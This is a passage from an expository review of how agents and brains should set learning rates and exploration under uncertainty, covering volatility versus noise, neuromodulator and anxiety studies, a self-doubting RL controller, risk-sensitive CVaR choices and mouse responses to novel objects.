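The first term, ω, is the probability that a jump has just happened. The second, τ, is the agent's uncertainty about its estimate as a share of its total uncertainty, much like the Kalman rate. Suppose the robot's predictions are usually off by about 5 cm (one standard deviation), one stop in 20 follows a jump, and all braking distances within a one-metre range are equally likely after a jump. With τ = 0.1, an error of 5 cm gives ω = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.11. An error of 20 cm gives ω = 0.95 and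 a learning rate of 0.96. In this model, a large surprise raises the learning rate because noise rarely produces such a large error.

That conclusion depends on what else can produce a large error. Suppose the distance sensor also fails on one stop in 20 and returns a random number from the same range. The robot should ignore a failed reading. After a 20 cm error, a jump and a failure are now equally likely, and the best learning rate falls to about 0.49. The robot cannot tell from the surprising reading alone how often the sensor fails, so it has to learn this from earlier experience or be given it by an engineer.

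(Neuroscientists often use "unexpected uncertainty" for volatility and "expected uncertainty" for stochasticity. As Piray and Daw point out, the theory that introduced these terms drew the line elsewhere. It reserved "unexpected" for sudden jumps and counted gradual drift as expected.)

When experimenters vary one kind of uncertainty at a time, people tend to learn faster when the odds change often and slower when outcomes are noisier. McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, varied both kinds in the same people, and the results were less consistent. In their first experiment, 80 people chose between two cups, one of which was more likely to hide a coin. The better cup switched three or seven times in a block of 135 choices, and its advantage was either more reliable (low noise) or less reliable (high noise). More frequent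 switches raised learning rates only when noise was low. Higher noise raised the learning rate for wins, the opposite of what the formula recommends, but only when switches were rare. When switches were frequent, noise mainly made people's choices more random. People may therefore handle noise partly by changing how they choose, which in the softmax rule means changing β.

### When one estimate is missing

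An agent that can estimate only one of the two quantities has to use that one to explain everything it observes. Piray and Daw simulated this by fixing the other estimate at a small constant value. When the true value of that other quantity changed, the agent's learning rate moved in the wrong direction.

| What the learner can estimate | Learning rate when noise rises | Learning rate when volatility rises |
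|---|---|---|
| Both | Falls | Rises |
| Volatility only | Rises (wrong) | Rises |
| Stochasticity only | Falls | Falls (wrong) |

A learner that cannot estimate noise treats every chance outcome as a change in its environment, while one that cannot estimate volatility learns most slowly just after a real change, because it mistakes the change for chance.

Some animal experiments fit this pattern. In one, rats learned that a light and a tone went together, and then the relationship suddenly changed. Healthy rats learned faster after the change. Rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a region involved in learning about rewards and threats, learned more slowly than rats with the same damage that had experienced no change. If the damage had only removed the response to surprise, the two groups of damaged rats should have learned equally fast. Piray and Daw interpret the slower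 learning as evidence that the amygdala helps detect volatility.

In a second case, monkeys with amygdala damage had more trouble than healthy monkeys when the rewarded picture switched. The gap was larger when rewards were perfectly reliable than when they were noisy, even though a reliable task is easier. In the model, a switch after a long run of perfect predictions produces a very large surprise, and a learner that treats this surprise as noise learns more slowly when it most needs to relearn.

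The model also accounts for two older findings that seem to conflict. Rats later learned faster about a stronger shock if an expected shock had unexpectedly been omitted a few times. But animals rewarded on only half of the trials took longer to give up when rewards stopped altogether. The model attributes the faster learning to a sudden break in a stable pattern, which suggests change, and the slower learning to outcomes that had been irregular all along, which suggests noise. Piray and Daw simulated existing experiments with their model, and they acknowledge that many of the individual results may have other explanations. The best support for the model is that the same mechanism accounts for so many of them.

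Engineers can build either fault into an agent without noticing. An agent that lowered its learning rate whenever Lee and colleagues' running average of squared prediction errors rose would have the fault in the table's last row. An agent that learns faster after every large error has the opposite fault, but will still pass a test that varies only volatility. A useful test therefore has to vary both volatility and noise, as McCoy and Lawson did with human participants.

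### What drugs and serotonin do to learning rates

In Doya's mapping, acetylcholine controls the learning rate. If that is right, a drug that acts on dopamine and noradrenaline should mainly change prediction errors and the randomness of choices.

Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, gave 102 people 20 mg of methylphenidate on one day and a placebo on another. Methylphenidate blocks the reuptake of dopamine and noradrenaline. Participants chose repeatedly between a blue and a green box. The odds stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and changed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile phases.

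On placebo, the average learning rate was practically the same in volatile phases (0.329) and stable ones (0.331). On the drug, it was higher in volatile phases (0.353) than in stable ones (0.299). The drug widened this gap (p = 0.015) without clearly changing the overall learning rate. The inverse temperature did not change reliably.

Participants did not make better choices on the drug. They chose the better box 69 per cent of the time in both sessions. Part of the reason may be that the task also showed a frame of "advice" around one of the boxes, and the weight people gave this advice affected their accuracy far more than their learning rates did. People also learned too fast throughout. Cook and colleagues calculated that the best learning rates for this task were 0.21 in volatile phases and 0.16 in stable ones. On the drug, people came close to the ideal gap of 0.05 between the two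 rates but stayed well above both.

*Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* (Kirschner, Molla and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect of methamphetamine, which also raises dopamine and noradrenaline. In the experiment, 94 healthy adults completed one drug-free session, one with 20 mg of methamphetamine and one with a placebo. They decided whether to gamble on pictures whose odds changed every 30 to 35 trials. The researchers fitted a model in which a parameter, eta, sets how strongly the size of the last surprise affects the learning rate.

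The drug reduced eta from 0.30 to 0.24 (p = 0.003), so surprise had less influence on learning. The reduction was larger in people who had scored poorly in the drug-free session (0.33 to 0.24), although the difference between the groups was uncertain (p = 0.08). When the odds were noisy, these low scorers chose correctly in the later part of each block 74 per cent of the time on the drug and 69 per cent on placebo. Across all participants, however, the drug did not reliably raise points earned (737 against 702, p = 0.17).

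The drugs may help people discount flukes, which would explain why one stimulant strengthened the response to volatility while the other weakened the response to surprise. On methylphenidate, the learning rate fell mostly in stable phases, where nearly every surprise is a fluke, though this decrease alone was not significant (p = 0.076). Kirschner and colleagues also simulated their task with Piray and Daw's model and found that the version that cannot estimate noise behaved much like their low scorers. They did not fit the model to people's choices, so the comparison is only suggestive.

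Neither experiment can show whether dopamine or noradrenaline was responsible, and neither manipulated acetylcholine, which may still affect learning rates in the way Doya proposed. But the results make it unlikely that acetylcholine is the only chemical involved.

Serotonin complicates the mapping further. Matias, Lottem and colleagues (2017), in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, taught mice that some odours predict water and others do not, and then swapped the odours. Mice whose serotonin neurons were silenced took longer to stop licking for water that no longer came, but they learned as fast as other mice when an odour began to predict water.

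In recordings, dopamine neurons became more active when a reward was better than expected and less active when it was worse. Serotonin neurons became more active in both cases, so their activity was closer to a measure of surprise than to a signed prediction error. Such a signal could help set a learning rate.

The neurons did not respond to every surprise, though. When mice expected a large drop of water and got a puff of air in the eye instead, serotonin activity was no higher than when the same puff had followed its usual odour. Matias and colleagues consider several explanations, including separate signals for reward and harm. This exception is a concern for anyone copying these neurons to make an agent safer, because an unexpected injury is the event that matters most. The mice whose serotonin neurons were silenced may have unlearned slowly because serotonin speeds up learning, or because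 it helps to hold back an old response.

Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018), in *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, found more direct evidence that serotonin affects learning. They reanalysed an experiment in which light pulses activated serotonin neurons while mice chose between two water ports. The original analysis had found no effect on the mice's preferences. Iigaya and colleagues noticed that the mice used two strategies. After short pauses, they mostly repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and switched after one that had not. After pauses longer than about seven seconds, their choices reflected many earlier trials. According to a model with both strategies, the mice learned more from trials with stimulation, but the effect appeared only in choices after long pauses.

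The experiment had only four stimulated mice and four ordinary ones. On trials without stimulation, the genetically modified mice learned more slowly than ordinary mice, and stimulation raised their learning rate to about the ordinary level. Stimulation could therefore have corrected a deficit rather than boosted normal learning. Serotonin also seems to affect patience, which is closer to the role Doya proposed.

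These experiments suggest that several chemicals influence the learning rate and that at least one of them also has other effects. Giving an agent a separate control signal for each metaparameter is still a convenient design, but the brain evidence does not show that animals work this way.

### Is anxiety a miscalibrated learning rate?

If healthy learning depends on telling change from noise, some psychological problems may come from confusing the two. Anxiety is the most studied case. It also matters for agents with affect-like signals, because a designer who adds "fear" or "doubt" presumably wants caution but might get something closer to anxiety.

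Browning and colleagues found that people with low anxiety learned faster in volatile conditions than in stable ones, while people with high trait anxiety (a lasting tendency to be anxious) adjusted their learning rates less. Researchers usually took this to mean that anxious people have trouble detecting volatility, but Piray and Daw suggest that they have trouble estimating noise. They would then mistake chance outcomes for real changes and learn quickly all the time, leaving little room to speed up when conditions do change.

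This explanation predicts that anxious people will have higher learning rates even when nothing is changing. Browning and colleagues did not find a significant effect of this kind. The correlation between anxiety and learning rate was strongest in the stable condition, as Piray and Daw's model predicts, but it was weak (r = 0.26, p = 0.16). A study of 122 people by Huang and colleagues provides better support. Its anxious participants were more likely to switch after a loss, and Piray and Daw's model reproduces that result.

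McCoy and Lawson's design allows a more direct test because it varies noise separately from volatility. In their first experiment, higher noise increased switching after a loss more in people with more anxious traits (p = 0.021), as Piray and Daw would predict. But the averages do not fit the theory well. Between low and high noise, switching after a loss rose from about 19 to 23 per cent of trials in the most anxious third of participants, and from 22 to 24 per cent in the least anxious third. Anxious people thus reacted more to the increase in noise mainly because they had switched less when feedback was reliable. They also chose the better cup slightly more often overall, which does not look much like a learning deficit.

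In the preregistered repeat, with 160 participants, anxiety again affected how people responded to the two kinds of uncertainty. This time, however, the effect was on how often they repeated a winning choice, and it depended on volatility and noise together. McCoy and Lawson consider the second experiment more robust because it had more participants, a better gender balance and more orders of conditions. Both experiments suggest that anxiety is related to learning under uncertainty, but their results differ on how, so the question remains unsettled.

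The wider literature is just as divided. Bruckner and colleagues group studies of anxiety by whether they find altered learning rates, poor adjustment to change, or no relationship. Results within the first group also conflict, since some studies link anxiety to faster learning from bad outcomes, but in one experiment that induced anxiety, learning rates fell. Two studies of lasting anxious and depressive symptoms found no systematic link with learning rates. The tasks and models differ so much between studies that any of these results might not carry over to another task.

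Some of the effect may not involve the learning rate. Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2025) had 181 adolescents and adults collect apples from trees that gradually ran out, in stable or volatile orchards. They expected anxious people to adjust their learning rates less well. Their title, *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments, and are disrupted by anxiety*, instead describes an effect of anxiety on how randomly people choose.

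This evidence is too mixed to show that anxiety is a miscalibrated learning rate. Piray and Daw's noise-blind learner is still a useful warning to engineers, whether or not it describes anxious people. A robot with that fault would react strongly to bad news without being careful, since it would abandon a safe corridor after one delay and then favor a risky shortcut after one lucky trip.

### An agent that doubts its own learning

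Some engineers have tried the opposite, making the agent learn more slowly when it runs into trouble. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, propose an agent that scores how far it should trust its own learning. They use "self-doubt" to mean a signal computed from the training process and do not claim that the agent feels anything.

The signal begins with the variance of recent prediction errors:

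instability = variance of the latest prediction errors

The agent compares instability with its running average. If instability is below average, trust rises by a small step. Otherwise, trust falls by a larger step. Trust stays between 0 and 1. The learning rate is the normal rate multiplied by a factor that depends on trust. When trust is below a threshold, this factor cannot exceed 1, so the agent may learn more slowly than normal but never faster.

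Because the steps are unequal, trust falls faster than it recovers. If it falls by 0.15 after each bad update and rises by 0.05 after each good one, four bad updates lower it by 0.6, and it needs twelve good ones to recover. With these steps, trust holds steady only if instability is below average on three updates out of four. When training is going normally, instability fluctuates around its average and will usually not meet this condition, so trust will drift towards zero. An engineer would have to choose the steps carefully, or add a margin so that small fluctuations do not count.

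The measure also cannot distinguish noisy rewards from a sudden change in the world, the fault described earlier. Both raise the variance of prediction errors, so the agent responds to both by learning more slowly, like Piray and Daw's learner that cannot estimate volatility. Variance also ignores constant errors. A robot that underestimates its braking distance by exactly 10 cm on every trip has an error variance of zero and would count as perfectly stable.

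Zhang and colleagues tested recovery from damage to the learning process. They trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and saved 23 checkpoints from stages of training where it performed well. They continued training from each checkpoint, but randomly flipped the sign of some advantage estimates. An advantage estimate measures how much better an action turned out than the agent expected in that situation. Flipping its sign teaches the agent to favour actions that turned out worse than expected and avoid those that turned out better. They later stopped the flipping and compared how well ordinary PPO and the self-doubting version recovered.

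| Damage from the flipped signs | Checkpoints | Self-doubt had the better final return | Self-doubt recovered more efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (return fell by less than 30%) | 11 | 55% | 36% |
| Moderate (30–50%) | 8 | 63% | 75% |
| Severe (50% or more) | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 23 | 13 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

These results are close to what chance would produce. A fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 23 tosses about a third of the time. The most promising figure, 75 per cent in the moderate group, is six wins out of eight, and a fair coin gives at least six heads in eight tosses about one time in seven. The checkpoints also came from a single training run, so they are not 23 independent tests.

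The controller Zhang and colleagues describe in their experiments also differs from the one they propose. It cuts the learning rate by 15 per cent when the agent's total reward drops by more than a threshold from one batch of experience to the next. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the variance of prediction errors, or the trust score built on it, is useful.

The paper's reported tests do not support its abstract's claim that the method "significantly reduces late-stage training failures" when rewards are corrupted. The tests corrupt the advantage estimates, not the rewards, and the method wins about as often as it loses. According to the discussion, the agent's average return in its worst 20 per cent of cases, which a safety mechanism should improve, may remain below that of some less cautious methods.

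### Does slower learning protect behaviour, or only training?

Self-doubt is still a reasonable response when the learning signal is corrupt and the agent's current policy is good, because each update is likely to make the policy worse and learning less limits the damage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system that schedules machine maintenance and starts getting false readings from a faulty sensor. The system should keep its old schedule until the readings make sense again.

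But if the sensor is fine and the machine has begun to wear out faster, the prediction errors could look much the same at first, even though the old schedule no longer suits the machine. The experiments do not cover this case. They change only the learning signal in a fixed environment, and the policy at each checkpoint was already good.

Suppose the robot stops in 50 cm on a dry floor and 60 cm on a wet one, and it allows 3 cm more than its estimated stopping distance when it brakes. When the floor first gets wet, the estimate is 10 cm too short. With a learning rate of 0.5, the shortfall on successive trips is 10, 5 and then 2.5 cm, so the robot overruns twice. With a learning rate of 0.1, it overruns twelve times.

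Suppose the floor stays dry but a faulty sensor reports a stopping distance of 42 cm. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate drops from 50 cm to 46 cm, and the robot overruns on its next trip. With a rate of 0.1, the estimate drops only to 49.2 cm, and the safety margin covers the error. Slow learning is safer in this case, whereas fast learning was safer on the wet floor.

Neither learning rate prevents the first overrun on the wet floor, so fast learning helps only if the robot survives it.

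The robot could do better in both cases by learning quickly from long stops and slowly from short ones. With rates of 0.5 and 0.1, it would adapt to the wet floor as fast as before and still mostly ignore the false reading of 42 cm. However, its estimate would be permanently biased upwards. If readings on a dry floor are 48 or 52 cm with equal probability, the estimate will average about 51.3 cm. A false reading of 80 cm would cause a larger error, raising the estimate to 65 cm, and the estimate would then take 26 trips to return to within 1 cm of the truth. The robot would brake too early on those trips, which wastes time but is safe in an empty corridor. This works because the engineer knows which kind of error is dangerous. An agent with a thousand estimates, or one followed closely by a cart that cannot stop as quickly, may have no such simple rule.

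These rules all change what the robot learns from its next stop, but they don't directly change how fast it is driving now. An agent that reduces its learning rate to zero keeps acting on its current policy, whatever that policy is. Zhang and colleagues describe their controller as determining whether the agent should learn, and leave control over exploration to future work. On a floor that might be wet, the robot should drive more slowly but learn its new braking distance quickly, so a single trust signal that reduced both its speed and its learning rate would wrongly slow its learning.

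## Should uncertainty make an agent explore more or less?

If the delivery robot suspects that a floor is wet, it can be cautious and slow down, because something unfamiliar may be dangerous. It can also explore by braking on purpose to find out how far it slides, because it will not learn how the floor behaves unless it tries. Researchers have built both responses to uncertainty into agents and have found evidence of both in animals.

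### Why exploring can pay

In the earlier example of a new building each day, the robot earned an average of 14.5 instead of 10 by trying the unmarked route on its first trip. It gained because it had nine more trips to use what it had found. With only one trip left, it would have gained nothing by exploring, because both routes would have averaged 1.

Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, call this kind of gain an exploration bonus. It is the amount by which the future use of information raises an option's value above what the agent expects from it now. Calculating the bonus exactly is impractical in any rich environment, so animals and engineers rely on shortcuts. Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, set out two common ones:

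directed exploration: score = Q + θσ + eZ

random exploration: score = Q + γσZ

Q is the option's estimated value, and σ is the agent's uncertainty about that estimate, expressed as a standard deviation. Z is a random number, usually between −2 and 2, and the agent draws a new one for each option at each choice. The weights θ, e and γ are fixed, and γ here is not the discount factor. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

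Suppose the robot values the left corridor at 3 with σ = 0.2, and the right corridor at 2 with σ = 1.5. With θ = 1 and e = 0, the directed scores are 3.2 and 3.5, so the robot turns right every time until its uncertainty about that corridor shrinks. With γ = 1, the random rule sends it right about 25 per cent of the time. Under both rules, exploration fades as the robot learns, whereas the softmax rule stays equally random unless something raises β. An obvious fix is to make β depend on uncertainty, and theories of noradrenaline suggest how a brain might do this.

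### Noradrenaline as a signal to explore

In a series of papers from 2002 to 2006, the neuroscientists Yu and Dayan proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the normal variability of the current context, and that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which follows a change of context. After such a change, old knowledge is a poor guide, so an animal should rely on it less and look for new options. Lee and colleagues describe the experimental support as incomplete. One of the favourable results is that people given a drug that blocks noradrenaline were worse at learning associations when unexpected changes occurred.

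Adaptive gain theory distinguishes two firing modes of noradrenaline neurons in the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brain stem. In the phasic mode, the neurons fire short bursts in response to events that matter for the task, which helps the animal concentrate on a known source of reward. In the tonic mode, their steady background rate is high, and the animal becomes restless and tries other things. *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* describes these modes as qualitatively different patterns, rather than different strengths of one signal. According to the theory, raising the background rate from low to intermediate helps the animal exploit what it knows, and only a further rise makes its choices noisier.

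In Doya's table, more noradrenaline means a higher β and less random choice, a pairing Doya based on phasic bursts. Lee and colleagues base theirs on the tonic level, so in their agent a stronger noradrenaline signal means a lower β and more random choice. Saying only that an agent has "a noradrenaline signal" therefore leaves unclear whether the signal makes the agent more or less random.

### Does noradrenaline make choices more random?

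Some animal experiments support the tonic version. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (Warren, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which rodents played against computer programs that tried to predict their choices. The animals exploited patterns in weak opponents and switched to random play against strong ones. Increasing noradrenaline release in part of the frontal cortex made them adopt random play more readily, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. In another experiment, raising the background activity of the locus coeruleus made animals more likely to abandon what they were doing in a foraging task. In people, wider pupils, a rough index of noradrenaline, preceded exploratory choices. But reboxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline, had no effect on exploration in the same kinds of task.

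Warren and colleagues ran their own test with a similar drug, atomoxetine. Twenty-two people took the drug on one occasion and a placebo on another. They played short games with two options of unknown value. The first four choices in each game were fixed, so the researchers controlled what each person knew. Participants then made one, six or eleven free choices. They explored more when they had more choices left, as they should. They were more drawn to the option they knew less about, and their first free choice was also more random.

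Across all conditions, atomoxetine reduced the extra noise in people's choices that came with longer games (p < 0.01), although it was expected to increase that noise. The reduction was partly because choices on the drug were already slightly noisier when only one choice remained (p = 0.07). When people knew equally much about both options, the estimated noise rose from 4.2 with one choice left to 9.6 with eleven on placebo, but only from 4.4 to 7.1 on atomoxetine. The drug had no effect on directed exploration. Warren and colleagues suggest that it may have strengthened phasic bursts more than the tonic level, or acted through other neuromodulators.

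Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, instead blocked noradrenaline. They gave 60 people either a placebo, a dopamine blocker or 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor. Participants picked apples from trees after seeing a few samples. Some trees were plainly poor, and choosing one is a sign of exploration that ignores value. People on propranolol chose these trees less often than people on placebo (p = 0.005) and chose more consistently when the same options came up again.

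This result fits the idea that noradrenaline adds randomness, but it is hard to reconcile with the previous one. Exploration became less random in both experiments, even though one raised noradrenaline and the other blocked it. Adaptive gain theory could explain both results if the two groups started on different sides of the intermediate level, but neither experiment measured their starting levels.

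The same dose of propranolol had a different effect in another apple-picking task. In *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022) asked 69 people to decide when to leave a tree whose yield was falling and travel to the next one. People on propranolol made less use of information about value, which looks more like an increase in random choice than a decrease. The tasks differ in many ways, so both findings may be right, but together they do not support a simple rule about noradrenaline and β.

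Noradrenaline may also affect how long an animal looks before it chooses. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, Xia, Maheu and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method than a drug that acts on the whole brain: they modified noradrenaline neurons in nine rats so that an otherwise nearly inert compound would activate them. The rats watched flashes on their left and right, with three quarters of the flashes on the rewarded side, and could answer at any time. When the neurons were activated, the rats waited longer and answered more accurately. In the fitted model, they needed more evidence before choosing. The share of answers unrelated to the flashes stayed at about 5 per cent, so the rats were no more random than before. They also started new trials sooner, so general sluggishness does not explain the longer waits.

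Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2018), in *Beta-Blocker Propranolol Modulates Decision Urgency During Sequential Information Gathering*, found that participants on propranolol, which blocks noradrenaline, gathered less information before deciding than participants on placebo (p = 0.015 and p = 0.010 in the two versions of the task). Neither version offered an unknown option to try, so these experiments do not test exploration in the usual sense. They do suggest that an uncertainty signal could also control how much evidence an agent collects before it acts.

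Part of the confusion may come from treating noradrenaline as a single signal. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, recorded from mice that chose between two water tubes whose odds changed. Neurons in the upper part of the locus coeruleus tended to fire more when a mouse switched tubes. Neurons with fibres to the cortex also tracked the reward prediction error, which Doya's table assigns to dopamine. Neurons lower down tended to be more active before trials the mouse ignored. A drug that raises noradrenaline everywhere would affect all these signals at once. The recordings fit the idea that some noradrenaline neurons help animals change course, though they do not show that the firing caused the switch.

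The standard account is still in use. *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*, for example, links high tonic firing to more variable behaviour. But the causal evidence in people is too inconsistent to justify a rule that lowers β whenever an agent is uncertain, so the rule has to be justified by how well agents perform with it.

### An agent that acts more randomly when unsure

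Lee and colleagues tested one such rule in an agent they call Doya-DaYu, after Doya, Dayan and Yu. It sets both its learning rate and its inverse temperature from uncertainty:

α(s, a) = E(s, a) / [E(s, a) + A(s, a)]

β(s) = 1 / [average of E(s, a) over all actions]

The agent estimates epistemic uncertainty (E) and aleatoric uncertainty (A) from an ensemble and squared prediction errors, as described earlier. If E is 0.25 and A is 0.75 for every action, α is 0.25 and β is 4. If the building then changes and E rises to 4, α rises to 0.84, so the agent learns faster, and β falls to 0.25, so it chooses more randomly. These effects last until its models agree again.

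Lee and colleagues tested the agent on five slot machines, or "arms". Each arm's payouts followed a bell curve with an average between −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of up to 2. After every 500 choices, all five arms had a 40 per cent chance of getting new payouts together. Lee and colleagues ran the test with 210 random seeds and compared the agent with an ordinary softmax agent and with one that adds a bonus for uncertainty. They measured regret, which is how much less an agent earned than it would have from the best arm.

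In each new context, the Doya-DaYu agent at first had more regret than the others. It then found good arms and settled on them, so its regret was lower by the end of the context and in total. The other two agents seem to have kept exploring for too long. Versions of the Doya-DaYu agent that received the true uncertainties instead of estimating them did even better. This supports the idea behind the formulas and shows that errors in the estimates hurt performance.

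Accepting high regret early is worthwhile in this test because every loss is small and the agent always gets another turn. The worst arm typically gives a reward about 7 lower per choice than the best, so choosing it a few times hardly matters over 500 choices. The same early exploration would be much more dangerous if one of the arms were fatal.

Suppose the robot has a safe action that it values at 1 and a fatal one that it wrongly values at 0, because it has never tried it. The softmax rule then gives these results:

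| Inverse temperature (β) | Chance of the fatal action per choice | Chance of at least one in ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 44% | Over 99% |

With the β values from the example above, the robot that has just detected a change in its surroundings will almost certainly have a fatal accident within ten choices, while the more confident robot is safer but still has an 84 per cent risk over a hundred choices. A high β only delays the accident because it doesn't correct the wrong estimate that causes it.

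Directed exploration can be worse. If the bonus for the untried, fatal action is greater than 1, the robot picks that action first because it has so little information about it. Some designers instead use novelty to make an agent more cautious. In an agent called SAGE, for example, a novelty signal makes a protective takeover of control more likely.

The formula for β has two further weaknesses. First, it averages uncertainty over all actions, so uncertainty about a harmless corridor also makes the robot more likely to choose the stairs. Second, its effect depends on the units of reward. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the gap in value between the two actions grows tenfold, but E, which is a variance, grows a hundredfold, and β shrinks by the same factor. In the example, β falls from 4 to 0.04 and the chance of the fatal action rises from 1.8 to 40 per cent, although the task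 is the same. Dividing by the square root of E instead of E would remove this dependence.

### Judging an option by its worst cases

An agent can also treat the same uncertainty as a reason to avoid an action. In the earlier example, five models valued one action at 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0, and another at 9, 1, 5, −2 and 7. Both average 4. An agent that adds one standard deviation as a bonus scores the first at about 4.1 and the second at 8, so it picks the second. An agent that uses only the lowest estimate scores them at 3.9 and −2, so it picks the first.

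Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a general version of the second method. It is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases, here called q. Suppose the left corridor always earns 1, while the right corridor earns 3 nine times out of ten and costs 10 the other time. The value of the right corridor then depends on q:

| Worst fraction considered (q) | CVaR of the right corridor | Choice |
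|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 | Right |
| 65% | 1.0 | Either |
| 50% | 0.4 | Left |
| 20% | −3.5 | Left |
| 10% | −10 | Left |

At q = 50 per cent, for example, the worst half of cases consists of the 10 per cent with the accident and another 40 per cent that earn 3, so the average is (0.1 × −10 + 0.4 × 3) / 0.5 = 0.4. At q = 100 per cent, CVaR is the ordinary average, so the agent is risk-neutral.

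CVaR can change which option the agent ranks higher, while β controls how closely the agent follows that ranking. At q = 10 per cent, the right corridor is worth 11 less than the left, but at β = 0.25 the robot still takes it about 6 per cent of the time. A cautious ranking therefore gives limited protection if uncertainty also makes the agent's choices more random.

CVaR also accounts only for outcomes that the agent's models predict. If every model in the ensemble wrongly values the fatal action at 0, the action's CVaR is 0 at every q, and the robot is no more likely to avoid it than before.

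### Mice near an unfamiliar object

Wild animals face a version of this problem when they meet something new, because it may be food or may attract a predator. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled how 26 mice responded to a new object. The data came from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues, who let mice get used to an open arena and then put an unfamiliar object near one corner. A visit began when a mouse came within 7 centimetres of the object. The visit counted as cautious if the mouse kept its tail behind its nose throughout, and as confident if its tail was ever nearer the object than its nose.

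Every mouse began with cautious visits. Twelve "brave" mice later switched to confident ones, spent a lot of time at the object and then lost interest. Five "intermediate" mice also switched, but the time they spent there did not fall. Nine "timid" mice made only cautious visits throughout the experiment, usually less often than at first.

In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse in a safe "nest" weighs curiosity against an imagined predator. Curiosity acts as a store of bonus reward that drains while the mouse is at the object and refills while it is away. A confident visit drains the store faster, because the mouse can attend to the object instead of watching for danger, but it also leaves the mouse less able to escape. The chance that a predator has detected the mouse by step t of a visit is

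h(t) = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θₜ)

Each θ is the extra risk of staying one more step. If θ₂ = 0.2 and θ₃ = θ₄ = 0.1, the mouse expects a 20 per cent chance of detection on a two-step visit, 28 per cent on a three-step visit and 35 per cent on a four-step visit. The hazard prior is the set of beliefs the mouse holds about these risks before it has any experience of the object. The arena had no predator, so every visit was safe and lowered the estimates. A safe short visit also makes longer ones look safer, because their risk includes θ₂. This is why the modelled mice gradually stay longer.

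Their behaviour also depends on how firmly they hold the prior. Suppose two mice both start by expecting detection on one short visit in four, but the first holds this belief as if it rested on four past visits and the second as if it rested on 40. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to 1/14, or 7 per cent, and the second's to 10/50, or 20 per cent. The first is soon ready for a longer, confident visit, but the second may lose its curiosity before its fear has fallen far enough.

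Shen and Dayan call the second pattern self-censoring. A timid mouse makes only short visits, so its caution keeps it from learning directly that long ones are safe. The model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually approach confidently, since nothing bad ever happens to them, but this could take a very long time. Forced exposure should speed it up.

In the model, the timid mice expect more danger from long visits than the brave mice do, and they are more certain of it. The brave mice have more flexible priors, which means greater epistemic uncertainty about the hazard. Uncertainty about danger therefore does not always make an animal more cautious, because it also makes safe experience more informative. An animal that starts with short visits can use that experience to become bolder.

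The model has a second source of caution, a CVaR objective with a separate q for each mouse. Timid mice generally got a lower q, which would mean they were more risk-averse. But Shen and Dayan could not separate risk aversion from pessimism about the hazard. A version with q fixed at 100 per cent, in which only the priors varied between mice, fitted the behaviour equally well, while a version in which only q varied did not.

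The corridor example shows why pessimism and risk aversion are hard to tell apart. At q = 50 per cent, the risk-averse robot values the right corridor at 0.4. A risk-neutral robot that estimates the chance of an accident at 20 per cent, instead of the true 10, gets the same value: 0.2 × −10 + 0.8 × 3 = 0.4. The two robots will make the same choices until they learn more. The pessimistic robot will start using the corridor once enough safe trips have corrected its estimate, while the risk-averse robot will avoid it even when its estimate is correct. An engineer who sees only that a robot avoids a room cannot tell whether it needs better information or a different objective.

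Another result suggests that the fitted values of q do not reflect a fixed temperament. Nine more mice encountered a familiar object in an arena where they had not seen it before. Eight of them behaved like brave mice, and as a group they had a higher q than the brave mice that faced an unfamiliar object. If q measured a lasting trait, familiarity with the object should not have changed it. The simplest explanation is that the mice thought the object was safer, and that the higher q partly reflects this belief rather than greater tolerance of risk.

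The model explains the mice's behaviour well considering that it reduces this behaviour to a few phases, but it has nine adjustable numbers for each mouse and cannot represent visits that become shorter. Akiti and colleagues instead explain the same data with a learned threat value that depends on dopamine released in the tail of the striatum, deep in the brain. When they destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region, mice spent more time near the harmless object and switched to confident visits sooner. In a separate experiment, mice with similar damage were also bolder towards a real threat. Unlike other mice, they did not learn to avoid water ports that puffed air at them.

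### Mice and agents in the same arena

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa et al., 2025) compared mice with reinforcement learning agents under threat. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water, while a robot chased them and blew air at them if it got close. The agents did the same task in simulation, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for getting caught. Each used TDMPC-2, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it.

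The mice reached the water uncaught in 86 per cent of runs, and the agents did so at a similar rate, about 80 per cent. But the mice often paused near the entrance and kept to the walls, and between them they visited 77 per cent of the arena, while the agents took direct routes through the middle, covered 21 per cent of the space and never waited. The agents also needed several air puffs before they learned to avoid the robot, whereas the mice avoided it after one.

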